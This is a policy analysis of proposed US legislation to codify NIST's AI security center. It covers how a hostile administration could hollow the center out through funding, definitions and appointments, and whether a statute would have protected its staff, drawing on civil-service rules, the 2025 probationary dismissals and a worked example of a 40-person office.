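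The new bill took the licensing job away from the center and gave it to an under secretary of commerce for AI security, a new official whom the commerce secretary would appoint. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that this official appears in a single line of the definitions. That is little basis for an office, but its duties are unusually firm. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the under secretary would have 180 days to issue each of three sets of rules. A court could enforce those deadlines even if the office had only one employee.

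If Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, the center would still have no statute, and the department would have a second AI office with legal powers the center lacks. A secretary could then plausibly argue that the center was redundant and fold its staff into the new office.

### What the House committee approved

The center itself is in a third bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which the House Science Committee approved in June. The bill derives from Obernolte's 2024 bill and would take the same section number in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. The committee worked mainly from its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which differs from the 2024 bill in several terms.

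| | House bill, 2024 | House bill, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Deadline to establish | None | 60 days |
| Director | The under secretary or a designee | A qualified director, within three months |
| Money authorized | $10 million for one year | $20 million a year for six years |
| Special expert hires | Up to 15 | Up to 15 |
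| Outside consortium | Required | Gone; the director must seek to consult outside groups |
| End date | After six years | After five years |

The purpose also changed. The 2024 bill listed safety among its aims, but the word "safety" does not appear in the 2026 text, which is mostly about national and economic security. The center would have to assess systems from American companies and foreign adversaries, and compare American capabilities with those of the adversaries, in practice mainly China.

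On the whole, the new text is stronger. It requires a director, while the center today has only an acting one. The director "shall" evaluate AI systems and set up a process for voluntary testing agreements with developers. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy. Because the bill places the center in NIST, a secretary could study moving it elsewhere and report to Congress, but could not move it without a new law.

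The committee left open how much funding to provide and how many technical experts to allow. Its chairman, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, said he supported more than the $20 million a year in the bill. Obernolte proposed removing the limit on technical experts but withdrew the amendment, conceding that the right number was not yet clear, Roll Call reported.

The limit also needs attention before a floor vote because its wording is ambiguous. The text allows "not more than 15 personnel under this subsection", and the same subsection contains the power to appoint the center's ordinary staff. Read literally, the limit might cap the entire center at 15 people. The sponsors almost certainly meant only the specially paid experts, but a secretary who wanted to shrink the center could use the literal reading to justify it. Because 15 is a maximum, a secretary could also comply without hiring any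 experts.

The bill also has smaller drafting errors. It assigns the work to an "Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Innovation", although the existing post is for standards and technology, and its table of contents still has the center's old name. Congress can fix these errors easily, but if they remain, either side in a lawsuit could use them.

### What a hostile secretary could still do

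If Congress passed the House bill as the committee received it, a later commerce secretary who wanted to close the center could not abolish it or leave it without a director for long. But the director would have no fixed term and no protection from removal, so the secretary could appoint someone who shared that goal.

The new director could then narrow the center's work by narrowing the definition of a "covered" AI system. Many of the center's duties apply to covered systems, and the bill lets NIST's head, acting through the director, define which systems those are. They would have to coordinate with other agencies, such as the White House science office, but a hostile administration would control those too. With a narrow enough definition, very few models would need testing. The bill also sets no minimum number of tests, so the director could evaluate one American model and one Chinese model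 a year and claim to have complied.

The public might not find out, because the director "may" publish evaluations but does not have to, and cannot release information from a company without its consent. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), at least required the center to publish the standards, guidelines and best practices it helped develop, but the substitute text dropped that duty six days later. The bill would therefore probably have allowed the center's reported halt in publishing research in 2026.

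Some of this discretion is sensible. A public report on how to get biological weapons advice out of a model would be dangerous, and a fixed definition of an advanced AI system would be out of date within a year. Congress could protect the center better without giving up that flexibility, for example by requiring a minimum number of evaluations each year and a confidential report on each to the relevant committees.

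The bill requires a yearly report to Congress on the center's budget, goals and any staffing gaps, due within 90 days of the president's budget request. The report would make a slow decline of the center harder to hide, though it would not prohibit one.

The simplest way around the law is to cut funding, since the bill only authorizes the $20 million a year and appropriators could again provide "up to" a smaller sum. The secretary could also appoint very few staff, since the bill calls for as many as the secretary "determines necessary".

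A secretary could also wait for the bill's provisions to expire, five years after enactment. The bill authorizes funding through fiscal 2032, but if Trump had signed it in December 2026, the law would have lapsed in December 2031, less than three months into that fiscal year. The center could stay open without a statute, but its survival would again depend on the executive branch.

### Where the bills stand

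None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The table gives the furthest step each is known to have reached.

| Text | What it would do for the center | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3952 | Establish it, with 17 functions | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in February |
| Great American AI Act | Establish it and have it license auditors | Discussion draft in June |
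| H.R. 9363 | Establish it, with a five-year limit | Approved by the House Science Committee in June |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Give the licensing to a new under secretary instead | Introduced in July |

By mid-September Congress had stalled on AI, and some House Democrats were asking Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The center had support and won every vote in the House Science Committee, but leaders have to find floor time for a small bill, and many members oppose provisions in the larger bills that might have carried it.

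The defense bill is again the most likely way to write the center into law. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for fiscal 2027 (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators can add unrelated measures to the final text, so the center could still get its statute before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

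If it doesn't, the sponsors will have to start again, though some will be in a stronger position. Cantwell is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee once Democrats take control. In October she released a broader plan for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Trump could still veto any bill Congress passes.

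## Whether codification would have protected the institute's staff

If Congress had passed one of the 2024 bills, the law would have required NIST to have an AI Safety Institute when 2025 began. The institute's employees would have had the same job protections, because neither bill limited the government's power to dismiss them. A statute would have helped them most if the administration had tried to close the institute. Instead, the institute stayed open while its leaders left, its mission changed and its parent agency fired new employees.

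### Office, position and person

Codification protects an office, which is a legal unit such as the institute. An agency can usually still abolish positions within that office, or dismiss the people appointed to them and leave the positions vacant.

Congress can also protect positions and people, but it has to write that into the law. It required the homelessness council to have at least five regional coordinators, which protected those positions. In 2020, the head of the agency that oversees Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, fired several network directors. Congress then barred the removal of network directors without a majority vote of a separate board, which protected one person at Voice of America, its director.

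In August 2025 officials tried to remove the broadcaster's director, Michael Abramowitz, without the required board vote. Trump had already fired six of the board's seven members. On November 10, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld an order protecting Abramowitz's job. Pillard's opinion in *Abramowitz v. Lake* (2026) found the removal rule consistent with the president's constitutional powers.

About 1,300 other Voice of America employees had no such clause. The agency put them on indefinite leave in March 2025, even though the broadcaster has a charter in federal law. The part of an early court order that stayed in force throughout the appeals required the agency to restore programming, which is a duty of the office and not a right of any employee.

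### The rules for each type of appointment

Most permanent federal employees work under the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. An agency can remove them only "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", and must first give them notice and a chance to respond. They can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. These rights take time to earn, and some people who work in a federal office never get them.

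| Appointment | When full protection usually begins | How the job can end most easily |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, competitive service | After one year | Dismissal in the first year |
| Permanent, excepted service | After two years, or one for eligible veterans | Dismissal during the trial period |
| Fixed term, competitive service | After one year, until the term ends | The agency lets the term expire |
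| On loan from another employer | Never, at the host agency | Either side ends the agreement |

Agencies fill competitive service jobs through the standard open competition, from which excepted service jobs are exempt. The Commerce Department doubled its trial period for excepted jobs to two years in 2017, according to its *Employment in the Excepted Service* (2017). Employees still in such a trial period are called probationary.

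A term appointment generally lasts more than one year and up to four, with longer terms possible for some scientists. After the first year, the agency cannot dismiss the employee at will before the term ends, but the employee has no right to another term. An agency can therefore shrink an office that relies on term appointments by letting them expire.

People on loan keep their jobs at a university, state agency or nonprofit while working in the federal office under an agreement, often made through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Many fellowships work similarly, with an outside organization paying the salary. If the agreement ends early, the person loses the federal assignment but may still have a job at their home organization.

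NIST can hire critical technical experts on special terms, but those terms do not promise tenure. A new expert would probably have less protection at first than an ordinary permanent employee, because excepted jobs at Commerce have a longer trial period. NIST's power to hire on these terms expires in August 2027 unless Congress extends it, as the Senate's 2024 and 2026 bills would have done.

### How a layoff ranks people

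In a reduction in force, the agency abolishes positions for reasons such as a lack of money or a reorganization, and it doesn't have to show that anyone performed poorly. But it has to use a formula to decide who leaves, based on four factors that Congress set in law: type of tenure, veterans' preference, length of service and performance.

The agency first decides which part of the organization the layoff covers and groups jobs that are similar enough for one employee to take over another's. Under the long-standing regulations, it then ranks the people in each group. Established permanent employees come first, newer permanent employees (including probationary ones) come next, and people on fixed terms come last. Veterans rank above others with the same type of tenure. The agency breaks the remaining ties by length of service, adding years for good performance ratings.

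The agency lays off the lowest-ranked employees first, normally with 60 days' notice. Some higher-ranked employees can take a lower-ranked colleague's job elsewhere in the area the layoff covers. Ranking protects employees much less when the agency abolishes every job in an office, because there may be nobody left to displace.

An agency can dismiss a probationary employee individually with little explanation, but in a reduction in force the same employee ranks above colleagues on fixed terms and is entitled to notice.

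### The dismissals of 2025

On Trump's first day in office, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal employment rules, told agencies to list their probationary employees and decide whom to keep. On February 14, OPM sent a follow-up email asking agencies to remove within three days those who were not "mission critical", according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026).

Agencies dismissed more than 20,000 probationary employees, according to the *Update on litigation over the mass termination of probationary employees* from Federal Worker Rights, a site that follows their cases. But most agencies kept the great majority of their probationary staff. GAO studied 11 agencies, including the Commerce Department, and found that 19% of probationary employees left during 2025, compared with 15% of all employees.

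Of these agencies' probationary employees, 19% left. About 79% of those departures were voluntary, and about 18% were firings, layoffs or expired appointments, which suggests that the agencies pushed out only about 3% of their probationary staff. The data may omit some people whom agencies fired and then took back under court orders. The voluntary departures also include people who accepted a buyout because they expected to lose their jobs anyway.

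Courts ordered agencies to reinstate many of the dismissed employees, but higher courts suspended those orders. In September 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to fire people, and the government appealed. In a separate case that month, an appeals court found that a group of states could not sue over the dismissals of new employees, although states could sue to save agencies that gave them grants.

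The employees have also brought class actions before the Merit Systems Protection Board. They argue that firing thousands of people to shrink the workforce is a reduction in force, so agencies should have ranked them and given them notice. An administrative judge rejected this argument from employees of the Department of Homeland Security. She reasoned that because the department had not followed the reduction-in-force procedure, the board could not hear claims about violations of it, according to Federal Worker Rights' *MSPB update* (2026).

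If that reasoning stands, an agency can avoid a challenge under the layoff rules by ignoring them. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the board, is considering that case and a similar one from the Interior Department. A class action by Commerce employees was still active at the last report.

Wydra, Gorod and Becker-Cohen (2026), in *Brief of Constitutional Accountability Center as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners*, argue in those two appeals that the dismissals were part of a reorganization that only Congress could authorize. Their argument relies on Congress's power over the structure of the government, but it gives only limited support to codification, because Congress created both departments by law long ago and their new employees still lost their jobs.

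Since April 2025, new employees have had even less protection. An executive order now requires an agency head, or someone the head designates, to certify in the last 30 days of the probationary period that keeping the employee would benefit the government. The agency can consider its own needs as well as the employee's work. A hostile director can therefore end a good scientist's employment by declining to sign, without having to build a case against them.

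In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) also proposed to take over appeals from probationary employees and limit them to a few grounds, such as partisan discrimination. Two months later, it proposed to take over layoff appeals as well. Under both proposals, OPM, which writes the president's employment rules, would judge complaints about how other agencies used them.

### Reaching permanent employees

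Lewis's *President Trump and the Federal Personnel System* traces how Trump extended control over federal employees. It starts with commissioners who had fixed terms and moves down through senior managers to the newest staff. By Lewis's figures, 200,000 people left the federal workforce in the first eight months. None of these methods required abolishing an employee's agency.

One of them is a new category called Schedule Policy/Career. It covers career employees in jobs that the president considers "policy-influencing", and agencies can dismiss them without the usual notice or appeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that they also lose statutory protection against practices such as retaliation for whistleblowing. Agencies must write their own rules against these practices, and the Commerce Department issued a bulletin on them in April 2026.

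*Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (Hsu, 2026) reports that Trump moved about 8,000 employees into Schedule Policy/Career on June 3, 2026. That is well under 1% of the federal workforce. *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career* (FEDagent) reports that about 97% of the positions were at or above the top grade of the main federal pay scale, and cites an official who said there were no plans to add more job titles.

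Most people who test AI models are probably too junior for the current list. But earlier guidance defined policy work broadly, including the handling of unpublished regulations or policy proposals, which many employees of a standards agency do at some point. Opponents are challenging the category in court. In its *Amended Complaint* (2026), the nonprofit Protect Democracy argues that the president is removing protections that Congress required.

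A codifying law could prevent this by keeping the center's scientists out of the category, but the 2024 bills didn't mention the issue. Codification might even make the director's job less secure. The House bill of 2026 would include the director in White House discussions of AI policy, which would make it easier to describe the job as policy-influencing.

### Dismissals that cite the Constitution

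The administration has also fired some permanent employees by citing Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president the executive power. On February 14, 2025, the Justice Department dismissed two assistant chief immigration judges, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch. The department argued that they were "inferior officers" whom it could fire despite the civil service law.

An administrative judge ruled for the dismissed employees in August 2025, but the Merit Systems Protection Board reversed the ruling in March 2026 and upheld the dismissals. Lawfare warned that the board's approach could take job protection away from a wide range of career employees.

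The full Federal Circuit agreed in June to hear the case, skipping the usual three-judge panel. Lawyers expected a hearing in the fall, according to Federal News Network's *Fired DOJ immigration judges granted rare full-court appellate hearing* (2026), and the court does not appear to have ruled yet. Members of Congress who filed a brief supporting the fired immigration judges argue that *Slaughter*, the June ruling on the president's removal power, concerned agency heads and does not settle the case.

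In October a federal court in New York rejected the administration's argument in a different case. Maurene Comey had been a federal prosecutor for almost ten years when the Justice Department fired her by email in July 2025, citing Article II. She alleged that the real reason was her father, the former FBI director James Comey, a longtime opponent of Trump.

In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Furman (2026) held that Maurene Comey's dismissal violated the civil service law and the separation of powers. He relied on nearly two centuries of Supreme Court precedent allowing Congress to restrict the removal of inferior officers. The government plans to appeal (The Dispute Index, *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful*, 2026). In December another judge let a fired immigration judge's challenge go ahead (Wagner, *Judge allows challenge to Trump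 administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*, 2026).

Comey won a strong legal judgment, but it took 15 months. By then she had another job, so Furman awarded back pay only until December 20, 2025, the date he inferred she had accepted that job. A specialist who leaves the AI center could likewise win a case long after starting work elsewhere.

The constitutional argument probably does not apply to an engineer who runs tests and reports the results to a supervisor. The Supreme Court has generally defined officers as people who hold a continuing post established by law and exercise significant authority. A director whose post Congress creates by statute would fit that definition better than one whose post exists only on the department's organization chart, especially if the director also licensed auditors. Codification could therefore give the administration a slightly better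 argument for dismissing the director.

Employees' rights also depend on who enforces them. Early in 2025 Trump removed Cathy Harris, a Democratic member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, and the board lost the quorum it needed to decide cases. The Supreme Court later declined to review her dismissal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. Once the board had a quorum again, it accepted the administration's constitutional argument in the immigration judges' case.

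Lewis points out that the administration can benefit even from cases it may eventually lose, because some last until they no longer matter. Such delays are especially harmful to a small technical office, where losing three specialists for a year can stop a whole line of work.

### What happened at the institute

The institute was less than 15 months old when Trump returned to office, so many of its employees were probably still on probation. Laurie Locascio, who had headed NIST when it set up the institute, left in January 2025 to run a private standards organization, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February.

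Later that month, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people. Many of them worked on the government's semiconductor program, but the report led to predictions that the cuts would gut the AI institute. In early March NIST dismissed about 70 probationary employees. No reliable public count shows how many of them, if any, worked at the institute. Other people left NIST by accepting the government's buyout offers, and the data do not show how many people resigned from the institute because of pressure.

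The institute's work changed while this was happening. Wired reported in March that new instructions for outside researchers working with the institute had dropped references to AI safety and fairness and included a request to reduce "ideological bias". In June Lutnick renamed the institute and gave it a mission focused on national security and American competitiveness. Some employees may have welcomed the new work, but anyone who had joined to study a wider range of AI risks had a reason to leave.

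The table asks what the 2024 bills could have done about each event.

| Event in 2025 | Most relevant clause in 2024 | What it would probably have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Director leaves in February | House: the under secretary or a designee leads the center | Nothing; someone must lead it, but nobody has to stay |
| NIST fires probationary employees in March | None on dismissals | Nothing, unless the institute became too small to do its work |
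| Staff accept buyouts or resign | Senate: more special expert hires | Little during a hiring freeze |
| NIST drops safety goals | Lists of functions | Perhaps a complaint to Congress; the duties were broad |
| Lutnick renames the institute | Senate: a name fixed by law | The legal name, but not the director's priorities |

Timing would also have been a problem. The defense bill that could have carried the Senate text became law on December 23, 2024. That text gave NIST 90 days to establish the institute, so the deadline would have been March 23, 2025, after the leader had left and the layoffs had taken place. The House bill had no deadline. At the time of the layoffs, an employee could hardly have argued that NIST had failed to establish the institute on time.

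Extra expert positions would not have helped much either. The Senate bill doubled the number of experts NIST could hire, but anyone hired in the few weeks between the law's passage and the first dismissals would still have been in a trial period.

The bills would have protected the staff mainly if Lutnick had decided to close the institute, which the administration didn't try to do. They might have reassured people who left because they expected it to close, but there is no way to tell how many left for that reason.

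### An office of 40

A made-up office makes the difference between these protections easier to see. Suppose a testing center has 40 people:

| Status | People |
|---|---|
| Permanent, past probation | 12 |
| Probationary | 14 |
| On fixed terms, past the first year | 8 |
| On loan | 6 |

If the department dismisses everyone on probation, the office falls from 40 people to 26. A statute like the 2024 bills would not change this number. It also would not give anyone a strong case that the department had closed the office, because 26 people could still run tests, hold meetings and write an annual report.

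Suppose each person, including those on loan, costs the office $200,000 a year. Salaries for all 40 people come to $8 million, and computing and other costs bring the total to $10 million. If Congress cuts the budget to $6 million and the director keeps $1 million for computing, $5 million is left for salaries. That is enough to pay 25 people, so 15 would have to leave.

The director can end the six staff loans first. If the other 34 people hold similar enough jobs to compete with one another, the layoff rules then remove the eight on fixed terms and just one of the 14 on probation. The other 13 would keep their jobs, even though all 14 lost theirs in the purge and the layoff leaves a slightly smaller office than the purge did.

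The results of a real layoff would depend on how the agency grouped the jobs. A permanent chemist could lose a position while a fixed-term software engineer kept one, because neither could do the other's work. A statute would not change the ranking, and authorizing $10 million or even $20 million would not replace money Congress had declined to appropriate.

If the secretary renames the office and changes its mission, nobody legally loses a job. Suppose eight of its 40 people then resign because they no longer believe in the work. The office is left with 32 people, with or without a statute. A law that fixed the office's name might persuade one or two to stay, but a law that listed the tests the office must run would be more likely to, because it would preserve the work they came to do.

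| Event | Staff left without a statute | Staff left with a law like the 2024 bills |
|---|---|---|
| Probationary purge | 26 | 26 |
| Budget cut from $10 million to $6 million | 25 | 25 |
| New name and mission | 32 | 32, perhaps slightly more |
| Order to close the office | 0 | At least a few, more if a court intervenes |

The last row shows the case where codification helps. Without a statute, the secretary can abolish all 40 positions, and the permanent employees can only hope to claim jobs elsewhere in the agency. A statute would require the secretary to keep enough people to do the work it mandates. The Minority Business Development Agency got 35 of its 49 employees back after a judge ordered it to restore its staff, but most of them were on paid leave and available to return. People whose loans or terms had already ended might not have been available.

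### The best case for codification

A statute could help staff indirectly by giving someone else, such as a member of the consortium in the Senate bill, grounds to sue. That would be valuable because a court might require employees to take their own complaints through the civil service system.

A statute would also give the institute supporters on the committees that wrote it. The regular reports required by the bills would give members a reason to ask why staff had left. Pressure from these members can protect staff without a lawsuit, because department heads need the committees' support for other things. This protection is less reliable when the committee's majority belongs to the president's party and doesn't want to confront the administration.

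Codification might also make budgeting steadier, because an authorized sum gives officials a number to request and makes it more awkward to request nothing. But Trump proposed eliminating the Minority Business Development Agency even after Congress had codified it, so the number is more useful to officials who already want to fund the office.

Recruitment is probably the strongest argument for codification. Someone leaving a well-paid job at an AI company has to believe that the office will still exist in a few years, and a law makes this easier to believe. Managers who are more confident about the office's future may also offer permanent jobs instead of fixed-term ones or staff loans from other employers. After a year or two, those permanent hires would have full civil service protection, which no 2024 bill gave them directly.

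Suppose the same 40-person office had a statute for several years and used that time to build a more permanent staff: 32 permanent employees, four on probation, two on fixed terms and two on loan. A probationary purge would remove four people instead of 14. The budget cut would still remove 15, including seven of the permanent employees, because secure appointments don't increase the budget.

This version of codification would have had to begin well before 2025, because a law passed in December 2024 would have given the institute almost no time to convert its staff before the first dismissals. The case for a statute is therefore stronger when an administration supports the office than when a hostile one is about to arrive, although that is often when supporters feel the need for a law most urgently.

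Congress could protect staff more directly by requiring a minimum number of career scientists, keeping their jobs out of Schedule Policy/Career, or forbidding the use of appropriated money for layoffs at the center. The November 2025 spending law, which reversed layoffs made during the shutdown, did more for those employees than the law that had created their agency. Such limits can also make it harder for a director to remove poor performers and hire people with new skills.

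### What a candidate can check

Anyone considering a job at the AI center or a similar office should ask about the type of appointment before asking whether Congress has passed a statute. A permanent job in the competitive service usually gives full protection after a year. An excepted job may take two years, and a fixed-term job can end on schedule even if the employee has performed well. After starting work, an employee can check the type of appointment and tenure on the official personnel form, the SF-50.

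Earlier federal service can count toward the probationary period only under certain conditions. Someone moving from a secure government job should get a written answer on this from the personnel office, because a move into the excepted service can mean a new trial period. Senior candidates should also check whether the position is on the Schedule Policy/Career list. Kupor (2026), in *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, tells agencies that the order's appendix lists the positions by agency. NIST uses its own pay bands, so the ordinary federal grade is not always a good guide.

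The source of the salary also matters, since a job may depend on the center's own funding of up to $10 million, on NIST's general research money, or on an outside employer. The candidate can ask how long that money is available and whether the position would continue if the center lost its share. Someone on loan should also get a written promise from their home institution to take them back if the government ends the assignment early.
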